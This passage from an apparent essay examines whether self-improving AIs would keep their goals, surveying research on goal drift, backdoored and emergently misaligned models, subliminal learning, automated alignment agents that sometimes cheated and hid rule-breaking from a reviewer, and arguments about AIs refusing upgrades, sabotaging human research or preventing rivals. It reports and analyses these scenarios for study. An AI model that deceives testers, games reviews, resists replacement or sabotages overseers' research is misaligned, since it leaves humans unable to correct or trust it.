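*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also deals with decisions. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would preserve their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketch basic preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

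### How much certainty the AI needs

The Löbian obstacle prevents an AI from getting one kind of proof that its upgraded self will have the same goals. This doesn't mean the goals will be different, so the obstacle weakens the reply from self-improvement less than it may seem to. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs as the best available model of how one mind can reason about a more capable one.

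A dominant AI could lose its reason to uphold a rule that protects the obsolete even without proof that its future selves will keep its goals. In the earlier example, the rule was worth upholding only if the chance of obsolescence was above 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. If an untrustworthy upgrade were the only danger, an AI that was 95% sure its future selves would keep its goals would put that chance at 5%, which is too low to make the rule worth upholding.

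But it would need that confidence about all its upgrades together. If each upgrade carries an independent 1% chance of spoiling the goal, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the first hundred will do so. The AI could instead limit the total risk across all upgrades to, say, 1%. It could accept a 0.5% risk on the first upgrade, 0.25% on the second and half the previous risk on each one after that, but each check would then need stronger evidence than the one before.

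*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system, SEA, that works on a similar principle. It accepts a change to itself only with a statistical certificate, and all the certificates share one fixed allowance for error. But SEA can change only its harness and a small component that steers its language model. The model itself stays frozen, so the checks can only select among behaviours it already produces. An AI that followed this design could predict more about its next version because the design rules out most ways of improving itself.

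Proofs may still be useful for the parts of an AI that are ordinary code. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a program should have to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself, and thinks that advances in software verification and language models make this worth revisiting. A proof might show, for instance, that a new harness can never overwrite the AI's backups, but it could not show what goals the network inside the harness has unless someone first wrote down what they were supposed to be.

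### Agents that lose track of a goal

A language model's goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in billions of trained weights, so researchers study them by watching what the model does. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in their instructions and put them in charge of simulated investments. The agents then either faced pressure to pursue something else or spent a long time on another goal as a means to the first. The researchers measured how far each agent's choices differed from those it made without the competing goal.

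Every model drifted somewhat from its goal, especially over long periods and under deliberate pressure. Capability made a large difference. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Models seem to drift partly because they imitate patterns in the earlier text more as that text gets longer. An agent that has spent weeks buying one kind of share may keep buying it because it has done so before.

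*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that used the same trading simulation, found that newer models largely resisted direct pressure. But many of them drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An AI that gave its logs to an improved version of itself might pass on its goal drift along with its knowledge.

Still, neither study altered a model's weights. Restarting the same model with a fresh copy of its instructions would remove the drift. A self-improving AI could therefore deal with much of this drift by restarting itself regularly and keeping its goal in view, but a restart would not undo a change to its weights.

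### Agents that get worse as they learn

Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer to self-improvement in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of agents that change as they work. They call changes that turn out to be harmful *misevolution*. An agent could update its model's weights, its memory, its tools, or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to do a job). They found harmful changes of all four types, even in agents built on leading models.

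In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious programs. After it built up a memory of its past work, it refused only 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. In another example, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings, then starts offering them to people who haven't asked. Other agents wrote insecure tools and later reused them. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

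These agents were learning to do their jobs better, and nobody had asked them to preserve anything else. Their decline is good evidence that an AI can't assume its standards will survive self-improvement, but weaker evidence about an AI that checks for such changes. Shao and colleagues found the fall in refusals by giving the agent the same kind of request before and after it learned. The agent could have run that comparison itself and discarded the new memory.

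### Training with unexpected effects

The comparison works only if the AI knows what to look for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave answers hostile to humans or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

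The code alone doesn't explain the change. When the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become hostile. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and to have applied it everywhere.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise looked normal. An AI that tested such an upgrade without knowing the phrase would have approved it.

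Inspecting the training data might not help either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of the model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Misalignment spread in the same way from a model trained on insecure code, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

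The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. It applies if two networks start from the same weights and one has then changed slightly. A small enough step of training the other network on the changed one's outputs, whatever their subject, will move it in the same direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

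This finding could help an AI that wants to keep its goals. If a model trains a copy of itself on text it has written, much as SEAL does, the copy may pick up the model's existing preferences even where the text never mentions them. But the copy would also pick up hidden faults, which the AI couldn't find by reading the text. The method would probably stop helping when the AI moved to a new architecture, which is when it would most need help keeping its goals.

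In both studies, humans chose the training data to see what would happen. Neither study tested a model that was free to reject the training, or one that could look for side effects and reverse them.

### AIs that correct other AIs

An AI might accept that training does some damage and repair it afterwards. The best evidence that AIs can make such repairs comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, helping with disguised harmful requests, and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured.

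Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before it saw any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The agents weren't allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

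The scoring penalized methods that did well on some tests but neglected others. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 5% on a third would score about 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero overall.

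The agents raised the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on further tests, one for each failure, that the agents knew nothing about. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also behaved better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

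For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. But new agents given the human ideas as starting points did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

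In a trial that resembles an AI preparing another for release, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. Published methods use at least a hundred times as many examples for this stage.

Together with the work on misevolution, these results suggest that self-modification can make an AI behave worse, and that AIs can repair much of this damage once someone has defined it. Here, humans chose the failures and checked that the tests measured them. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a self-improving AI would need several independent measures of its goal.

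Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, or built training data to imitate the test. Others hid a rule-breaking step so their method would pass an automated review. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. A dominant AI that used copies of itself to design and approve its upgrades might have the same problem, though its copies would have less reason to cheat if they all cared more about the final goal than about their scores.

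*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a chain in which each AI helps to align the next. It warns that even if no AI sabotages the work, the research could look convincing but contain a serious mistake, leaving everyone confident in a misaligned system. The danger is greatest for questions without a clear test of success, where humans and AIs may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this difficulty. A dominant AI couldn't avoid it, because it would want to know whether a more capable version would still share its goal in situations it can't yet imagine.

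### What a successful test can establish

An AI could at least test its next version far more thoroughly than people test each other. It could make thousands of copies of that version, put each in a different situation and compare their choices with its own. If 60 randomly chosen situations produced no bad choice, it could be 95% confident that the new version would choose badly in fewer than 5% of similar situations. It would need about 30,000 situations with no bad choice to lower that figure to one in 10,000.

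These figures apply only to situations like those in the test. The model with the secret phrase could pass any number of tests that didn't contain the phrase. For a new version of a dominant AI, taking control might work like such a phrase. A version with different goals would have good reason to behave well until then, because the old AI would otherwise reject it. It might also recognise when it was being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that current models often can.

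The old AI could reduce this risk by making small changes, so that each new version had little ability to deceive the one before. It could also hand over power gradually and keep the means to take it back. But at some point it would have to let the new version act without supervision, and no earlier test would have fully matched those conditions.

To test deliberate self-modification directly, researchers would give an AI a measurable goal, let it choose its own upgrades, with the freedom to test and refuse them, and check after many rounds whether the final version still pursued the original goal. None of the studies of trained networks described here did this. The agents in the misevolution study changed themselves without trying to preserve a goal. Chen and colleagues' agents worked deliberately, but on other models and towards goals that humans had set.

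Until an AI had better evidence that its improved self would keep its goals, it would have to decide how much risk to accept with each upgrade. The legal scholar Peter Salib concludes that AIs in this position would hold back from improving themselves. Holding back would be easier for an AI without rivals.

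## Declining to improve, and being overtaken by rivals

An AI that can't tell whether an upgrade would keep its goals could refuse the upgrade. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would do that. He starts from the usual reasons for fearing advanced AI: a highly capable system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. Salib thinks that if these reasons should worry humans who are about to build something more capable than themselves, they should also worry an AI in the same position.

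### Why an AI might fear its own retraining

In Salib's simplest example, a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger AI starts dismantling the first one's hardware. Giving both the goal of making paperclips might not help. If each AI's goal covers only the paperclips it makes itself, they will compete for the same metal, and the stronger one will win.

The AI could avoid creating a competitor by retraining itself with the same reward function its developers used. Salib thinks this is dangerous too, because the AI may never have acquired the goal that the reward function describes. It may instead have come to value something that usually went together with reward during training, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

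Suppose the developers rewarded the AI for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal because that was how it made them. It then retrains itself to make more of them. Casting paperclips in moulds turns out to be more efficient, so the new version comes to value casting. The new version is an improvement according to the reward function, but a disaster by the original AI's standard, because the original AI wanted bent metal.

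Salib cites a real case in which an AI in a virtual environment was rewarded for using keys to open locked chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was worthwhile. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. He thinks humans have misgeneralised in a similar way. Natural selection favoured having descendants, but people value food for its own sake, and few would agree to starve so that their descendants could be 20% more fertile.

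An AI could copy its reward function exactly but not its real values, because it can't find those in its own weights any better than its developers can. Salib concludes that aligning a more capable AI would be roughly as hard for an AI as it is for humans.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives two reasons to doubt this. An AI might find another AI's mind easier to interpret than a human would, since the two might "think" in the same language. Each AI would also need to align only a slightly more capable successor, so alignment need not become much harder as capabilities grow. But while small steps make each check easier, they require more checks, and the small risks from each one add up.

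Salib's metal-bending AI could also test a retrained copy of itself and delete the copy if it preferred casting metal to bending it. So his argument gives an AI a reason to refuse retraining only if the AI can't trust its own tests of a more capable system.

### Copies and faster hardware

Salib sees some risk even in making copies or buying faster chips, which don't change the weights. Exact copies would have the same goals at first, but large groups often behave in ways their members don't want, as companies and governments do. Each copy's goals might also refer to itself. If an AI wants to maximise the metal it personally bends, each copy will want to maximise the metal that it bends, and the original will have created competitors. Salib expects such goals to be common because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip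 would teach it very little.

But this doesn't determine what the AI learns. If it gets a reward each time it makes a paperclip, it might come to value either making paperclips or there being more of them, since both always happen together in training. Either could result under Salib's own account of misgeneralisation.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a limited and fairly low-risk improvement. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give humans a chance to notice. Running faster might also change its priorities, as it might for an emulated human brain that found the physical world too slow to deal with. This last objection seems his weakest, because an AI that changes its methods can still have the same final goal. An AI that followed his advice might therefore refuse retraining but keep adding hardware.

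### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
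| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later solve alignment. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might find unexpected ways to pursue goals of its own. That knowledge is enough to see the danger, but improving itself also takes advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. Humans fit this pattern. Most can understand the danger when a Terminator film depicts it, a small number can advance the state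 of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans and AIs of similar ability would then both be trying to solve alignment, and humans might succeed first.

Salib also argues that most of the dangerous orders would be good news if they proved likely. AIs would tend to solve alignment before learning to improve themselves only if alignment were the easier problem. Humans can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to solve alignment too. If AIs could solve alignment without even noticing a risk, alignment would have to happen often by accident. He is less reassuring about AIs that improve themselves before they see the risk, though he expects them to stop once they see it.

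This ranking assumes that AIs find problems easy or hard in roughly the same order as humans. Salib acknowledges that there may be no single scale of difficulty, but thinks successive GPT models have improved broadly enough to suggest one. In his essay on AI property rights, however, Guive Assadi writes that models good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but their skills don't go together in the same way human skills do. When he wrote, the best models were far better at competitive programming than almost all employees of leading technology companies, yet couldn't fully replace a junior developer. An AI might become good at improving AI systems while remaining poor at judging what the improved systems would do to it.

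### Gans's earlier model

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which models a "jungle" economy where a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without spending anything. A paperclip-making AI begins with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. It will keep doing so as long as the next person it becomes able to rob owns more than the AI must spend on the extra strength. If this holds for everyone up to the strongest human, the AI takes everything.

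Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all the available resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would get no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It can safely use a research AI that finds better ways to make paperclips, because the research AI can't seize anything and would have the same reason not to create a power specialist. The paperclip AI therefore remains weak and gets its resources only through voluntary trade.

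Gans argues that giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized would not solve the paperclip AI's problem, because the specialist could never be quite certain it had finished the job. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it needed more.

Salib objects that Gans relies on two debatable assumptions, that AIs must improve through power-seeking specialists and that they can't solve alignment. He says his own argument needs neither, although the pause he predicts also ends once AIs solve alignment. Gans points out that his result no longer holds if a single, integrated AI can improve itself and commit its later self to its original goals, but he doesn't try to settle whether an AI could do this. His model assumes from the start that an AI can't improve itself in place, so it doesn't refute the reply that one could.

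### What recent progress can test

In 2024, Salib judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, and Chen and colleagues have shown that AI agents can help with alignment too.

So far, the abilities have appeared in roughly the order Salib expected. GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a more capable AI, and nobody has yet solved alignment. But an AI that can explain a risk when asked may not act on it, and progress on alignment has not lagged far behind progress on self-improvement.

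New Claude models have continued to complete longer software tasks, so the plateau has not appeared. This doesn't refute Salib, because his prediction was about what AIs would choose, and companies decide whether to train another model. They can also retrain a model that refuses to help. A model that helps build its successor may have no lasting goals to protect, or may have had no real chance to refuse.

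*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that an AI free to refuse might still choose to help, either because it wants to speed up progress or because it thinks its successors' goals will be close enough to its own. But the post argues that helping would be a mistake before anyone has solved alignment, unless the AI values faster progress for its own sake.

### Holding back among rivals

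If rivals keep getting better, they will eventually supersede an AI that refuses to improve itself. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) recommends that an AI improve itself slowly by buying hardware, acquiring new modules and continuing to learn. He advises against major changes to its architecture, which might make it stop working or create a "child" that it can't control. But he accepts that fear of being outperformed could force an AI to move faster than it would like.

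Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of staying ahead of its rivals if it doesn't upgrade itself. A risky upgrade would raise this to 90%, but has only a 50% chance of preserving its goals. Its original goals have a 10% chance of prevailing if it refuses the upgrade and a 45% chance if it accepts, so it should accept. A dominant AI with a 95% chance of staying ahead without the upgrade should refuse it. Competition can therefore make an AI take risks with its goals that it would avoid if it had no rivals.

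A few AIs that judge the risk differently are enough to start this race. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 99% chance of declining to improve itself, the chance that all of them would decline would be only about 37%. An AI might go ahead because it doesn't care what its successor wants, or because it wrongly thinks it has solved alignment.

Only an agent that can stop its rivals escapes this problem. It would have to stop humans from training better AIs and existing AIs from improving themselves. If it could do both, it could delay its own upgrades for as long as it needed to check them.

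Yudkowsky and Soares are less optimistic than Salib about how an AI might use such a pause. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable becomes dangerously capable before it has solved its own alignment problem, so it doesn't need a superhuman successor to become a threat. On their account, an AI could agree with Salib that it should wait, but first make sure that nobody can overtake it. Salib sees the pause as a chance for humans to solve alignment, but a sufficiently capable AI could use that time to prevent them from doing so.

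If careful AIs can't stop rivals from overtaking them, the first premise of the obsolescence argument is true of them, and they have some reason to want superseded AIs to be protected. But a rival that overtakes them by accepting risky upgrades won't necessarily respect the precedent they set.

### Agreeing to stop, or merging

Salib suggests that AIs might escape this race by acting together. They could reveal their plans by sharing their code, and an AI might be able to predict what an exact copy of itself would do. Very few AIs, perhaps only one, may be capable of self-improvement at first, which would make agreement easier. In a note, he adds that the situation may be a *stag hunt* rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, while in a stag hunt, a player would rather hold back if everyone else does, and races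 only for fear that the others will. AIs that feared their own upgrades would fit the stag hunt better, so they would mainly need assurance that the others would hold back too.

AIs that declined to improve themselves would also need to stop humans from building better ones. Salib imagines the AIs secretly corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware and producing false results that lead to dead ends. The AIs would have another motive for this, since developers usually stop running a model once they have a better one. Such sabotage would require AIs capable enough to hold back research around the world but unable to align even a slightly better version of themselves. This combination is possible, but humans would then face a group of AIs that had learned to work against them.

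Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly. He points out that even fully rational parties can fail to reach an agreement if they can't reveal what they know without losing an advantage, or can't bind their future selves. AIs could show each other their weights, but that may not be enough, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He is more intrigued by *treaty bots*, AIs that the parties would build together to enforce an agreement. But one party could hide a back door in the bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly.

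AIs could also merge, or build a joint successor that pursued all their goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Turchin suggests weighting each AI's goals by the share of resources it contributes. Suppose one AI holds 60% of the resources and another holds 40%, and a war between them would destroy 30% of the total and leave the rest to the winner. If each AI's chance of winning equals its share, the stronger can expect 42% of the original total and the weaker 28%. Both would do better with a joint successor that divided its efforts 60–40. Turchin adds that this works only if all the AIs cooperate and know that the others will.

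A merger removes the rivalry but not the alignment problem. If the joint successor is more capable than its founders, they still have to check that it will pursue the agreed mixture of goals, and each has to check that the other hasn't cheated. They could make this easier by building a weaker treaty bot that only prevents upgrades while they work on alignment.

If a merger succeeded, the AIs that merged would no longer need a precedent to protect them, because their joint successor would already be working for their goals. Humans might not benefit, since they would receive a share under Turchin's formula only if the AIs counted human property as a contribution instead of dividing it among themselves.

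### How quickly one AI could pull ahead

An AI would find it easier to stop its rivals if it improved much faster than they did. This might happen through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve the software used to build AI, and the better AIs then improve it faster still, while the available chips stay the same. Assadi describes a model of this process by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

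A simplified example shows why progress slows down when *r* is below 1 and speeds up when it is above 1. Suppose research speed is proportional to software efficiency. If *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple for efficiency to double. Starting from 100 units of research, the first doubling takes another 300 units and the second takes 1,200. The AIs work twice as fast during the second doubling, but it still takes twice as long as the first. If *r* is 2, total research only has to grow by about 41% for each doubling, so the first takes about 41 units and the second about 59. With research running twice as fast, the second doubling takes only about 71% as long as the first.

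Assadi considers the evidence on *r* very noisy. He most trusts the estimate from a computer chess program, because researchers could track changes to the program's code. That estimate is also the lowest. Other estimates rely on much rougher measures of research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Estimates for soybean yields and most other fields with reliable measurements are below 1, while those for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He puts the chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research at about 50%.

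He puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at only 5–10%. Recent progress has relied on growing supplies of chips and data, and an explosion would happen too quickly for outside supplies of either to grow much. The AIs would have to generate their own data, from which they could learn more about chess but not about geography.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a somewhat higher figure in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, putting the probability of the "much larger" software explosions at perhaps 10–20%, though he says he could easily change his mind. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because MacAskill's covers only very large explosions and Assadi's covers explosions of any size. If they mean the same thing by the term, MacAskill's probability for an explosion of any size would have to be at least 10–20%.

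Neither figure is the probability of a singleton. Several AIs might take part in the same explosion, or one company might share its advances with others. An AI could also become dominant without an explosion by seizing key infrastructure or merging with its rivals.

### Whether a singleton could stay united

Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium magazine, argues in the magazine's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no AI could remain a singleton. He first explains why one might emerge. An AI may be able to modify its own mind and expand its hardware far more freely than humans can. Power also tends to reinforce itself, since the strongest agent can use it to dominate the others. Advanced technology could therefore lead to one ruler, or to a group of AIs that cooperate so closely that they act as one.

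Tivy thinks success would destroy this unity in several ways. A ruler's values rest on assumptions about the world, and its own actions would make those assumptions obsolete. His example is American liberty, which he thinks was clearer in the eighteenth century than it is now. A large AI would also need different parts to do different jobs or try different strategies, and these would compete for resources, as military branches and government agencies do. With no outside enemy to force them to cooperate, they would eventually fight. He adds that MIRI spent years looking without success for a kind of agent that could provably trust itself.

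The comparison with government agencies depends heavily on what the AI's parts want. Officials have careers and budgets of their own, so they can fight even when they share a larger purpose. If every part of an AI cares about the same total number of paperclips, the parts may disagree about how to make them, but none gains by winning resources that another could use better. If the parts instead have the self-referential goals that Salib expects, Tivy's fears are much more plausible. The failure to find a proof is weaker evidence, because Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving certain things about its later self but doesn't imply that its parts will turn against each other.

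If Tivy is right, every dominant AI will eventually be in danger of being superseded, as the obsolescence argument requires. But he expects the AIs that follow to live by "the law of the jungle", and thinks successful AI would lead to human extinction, so his view doesn't support the premise that stronger agents will follow precedent.

People also disagree about whether competition will continue to shape what AIs value. One side argues that an AI with any goal can compete ruthlessly by gathering resources first and spending them on its goal later, so its goal need not put it at a disadvantage. The other side responds that the AI must preserve its goal while it competes, and checking every new version takes time. An AI that doesn't care exactly what its descendants want can skip those checks.

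A small difference in growth rate could become a large difference in resources over time. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. The careless one doubles its resources every year, while the careful one takes 1.2 years because it checks each new version. After 20 years, the careless AI's descendants have about ten times as many resources as the careful one's, though they may have lost the original goal.

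The careless approach has the greatest advantage when many resources are unclaimed, as they would be at the start of space settlement. Where others already own everything, reckless growth is harder and being careful is less of a disadvantage. A singleton could end the race by preventing anyone from expanding without permission, but it would still have to prevent the same competition among its own parts. If it suppressed all internal competition, it might become less able to adapt.

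### What could still surpass a dominant AI

Even an AI that had defeated every rival on Earth could lose control of its own colonies. In *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) points out that the speed of light limits how closely an AI can supervise distant parts of itself. If it sent a copy to a star 1,000 light years away, it would have to wait at least 2,000 years for an answer to any question. The copy could change its goals and grow much stronger in the meantime.

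Chakrabarti suggests that the AI could reduce this danger by sparing humans, which would help establish a norm that AIs do not eliminate their creators. This is close to the obsolescence argument, except that the stronger agents are the AI's own creations. But the AI would design those creations, so it could try to build the norm into them directly. Its treatment of humans would matter only if that design failed and its creations still cared about the example it had set. The AI could also send out simpler machines that had little ability to change, or choose not to expand, though it would then grow more slowly.

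A civilisation that developed elsewhere would be harder to guard against, because the AI would have had no part in designing it. It might be older and more powerful, and the AI might learn about it too late to catch up. Chakrabarti argues that such a civilisation could judge whether to trust the AI by how it had treated humanity, whose radio signals have been leaving Earth for decades. This would give even an ageless AI a reason to want a good reputation. An AI that had stopped improving itself to protect its goals would be especially vulnerable, since no agreement on Earth could slow progress elsewhere.

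Turchin also considers that the AI may be in a computer simulation whose owners want to see how it treats its creators. He estimates a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests the AI's behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is mainly about whether the AI harms its creators, for a combined chance of 0.5%. He thinks humans could live well on a millionth of the AI's resources, so treating them kindly would take far less from the AI than its expected loss from failing the test. Even a much smaller chance of being under someone else's control could then justify restraint.

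Turchin's probabilities are guesses, and an imagined observer might want almost anything. He replies that the options are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can change its mind later, whereas killing them is irreversible. Donald Hobson, who read an early version, objected that an AI that cares only about paperclips in the real world will act as though it were there, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin answers that its creators might be testing it before they release a copy into the real world, in which case failing the test would mean fewer real paperclips.

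If an AI lived in a simulation, the simulation's owners could switch off the computer it ran on, however much the AI improved itself.

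## Whether gradual self-modification counts as succession

An AI that had defeated every rival could still lose power to its own later versions. The idea that an AI could avoid being superseded by improving itself assumes that the upgraded AI is still the same AI. But an AI could change one part after another until nothing original was left. This is the problem of the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one at a time until none of the old ones remain. If the result is a new ship, then an AI that gradually modifies itself may also be superseded by a new AI.

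### Tests for being the same AI

One test of identity is physical continuity. A person's body persists even as its matter changes over the years. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment as a social contract, contrasts this with the view that people persist through continuity of their psychological traits, and applies the psychological view to AIs.

The physical test fits AIs badly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a single conversation with a language model may move between chips in data centres on several continents. An AI can also change a great deal while its hardware stays the same. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) classes retraining a model as a redesign of the system, even though every chip may stay in place. The test makes more sense if it is about whether the stored code and weights,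 as well as the chips, changed only a little at a time.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known psychological test. Two people at different times are psychologically *connected* if direct links join them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention carried out later. They are psychologically *continuous* if overlapping chains of such links join them. For example, a woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten is still linked to that child by a chain if she remembers being forty and, at forty, remembered being ten.

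Parfit called the combination of connectedness and continuity *Relation R*. Versions of it differ on what may cause the links. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes a version that allows any cause, while *What Matters in Survival*, a chapter on Parfit's view, requires the right kind of cause. If any cause will do, an AI restored from a file on new machines has survived just as well as one that never stopped running.

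For software agents, Bostrom suggests judging identity by goals instead. Such agents might swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities until they resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals. He thinks it might then be more useful to tell them apart by their final values, as "teleological threads". An agent would survive, in the sense that mattered most to it, as long as something kept pursuing its goals.

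Arbel and colleagues reach a similar view from law, where a court has to know which AI to punish. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. In a second version, both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and leave Betty free to continue, so the law has to treat them as one agent. The twins have two bodies and two sets of memories in both versions, and only the structure of their goals differs.

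### Three ways to replace an AI

Consider three things that might happen to a paperclip maximiser:

- *Steady replacement.* It replaces a different 1% of itself every day for a hundred days. Every version wants only paperclips.
- *Drifting replacement.* It replaces itself at the same pace, but each day it also moves 1% of its effort from paperclips to stamps. On day 100 it wants only stamps.
- *New construction.* Engineers switch it off and build a new system from scratch. The new system has exactly the old goal but none of the old memories.

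| | Physical continuity | Psychological continuity | Same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting replacement | Yes | Yes | No |
| New construction | No | Mostly no | Yes |

The first column is based on the assumption that something can stay physically continuous while all its parts change, as a human body more or less does. On day 100, all three AIs would fail a stricter test that required some of the original material to remain.

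The tests produce the same result for steady replacement but opposite results in the other two cases. The drifting AI has an unbroken history, and each day's version remembers the day before and keeps 99% of the previous version's priorities. By the physical and psychological tests, it is still the original AI, although it now does nothing that the original wanted. The new system shares no history with the old one but carries on exactly the same work.

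Copying the old memories into the new system would change its result on the psychological test. The system would then resemble the traveller in Parfit's teletransportation thought experiment, in which a machine destroys someone's body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. Some people think the traveller wakes up on Mars, and others think only a replica does. *The unimportance of identity* explains the dispute with two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike (qualitatively identical) without being the same ball (numerically identical). The new AI's goal is qualitatively identical to the old one's, and a paperclip maximiser has no reason to require numerical identity as well.

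There is no single day on which the drifting AI stops being the original. Arbel and colleagues leave a similar case open. They imagine an agent that begins as one Claude model and gradually receives new weights, instructions and conversations, and they note that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive.

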